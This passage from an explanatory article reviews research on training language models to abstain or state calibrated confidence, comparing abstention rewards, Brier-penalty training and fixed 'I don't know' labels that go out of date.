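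Results have been better with a single fixed reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that favours expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3 8B, which had rarely abstained, declined 55 per cent of the questions in PopQA, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. If it had abstained at random that often, it would have lost 55 per cent of its right answers, so it had some useful ability to tell which questions it would get wrong.

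A decision to abstain gives less information than a stated confidence, however. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining and then asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times that of the model trained with the Brier penalty. They point out that such a reward only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold. A model that stops attempting hard questions also loses the chance to learn how to solve them.

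### Labels that go out of date

Before researchers turned to reinforcement learning, they mostly taught models to express doubt by example. They found questions that a model got wrong, replaced its answers with "I don't know" or marked them as low-confidence, and trained the model on the result. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning similarly trains models on answers with added hedges. Bani-Harouni and colleagues note that the confidence a model learns to express this way can be no better than the labels it was trained on.

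The labels also reflect what the model knows at one moment. Suppose a developer uses "I don't know" as the label for a question about Kalai's birthday, and the next version learns the date from new text. Training that version on the old label teaches it to withhold a fact it knows. The opposite mistake is to train a model on correct answers it doesn't know, which may teach it to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new facts at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

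"I don't know" labels based on a model's first answers can go out of date within a single training run. Damani and colleagues' model went from 40 to 62 per cent accuracy on HotpotQA, so such labels would have been wrong for at least 22 per cent of the questions by the end. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it scores each new answer as the model produces it. Damani and colleagues suggest that this constant adjustment may help explain why their model's confidence carried over so well to unfamiliar questions.

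Fresh labels can't fully explain the advantage of the model trained with the Brier penalty. Their separate classifier had fresh labels, since it learned from the answers of a fully trained model, but its AUROC on unfamiliar questions was only 0.58, against 0.68 for the Brier-trained model. They suggest that the model may also benefit from reasoning in writing about its uncertainty and from using the same network to answer and to judge. The written reasoning accounts for only part of the benefit. When they told the model to skip this reasoning, ECE on unfamiliar questions rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained on right-or-wrong marks.
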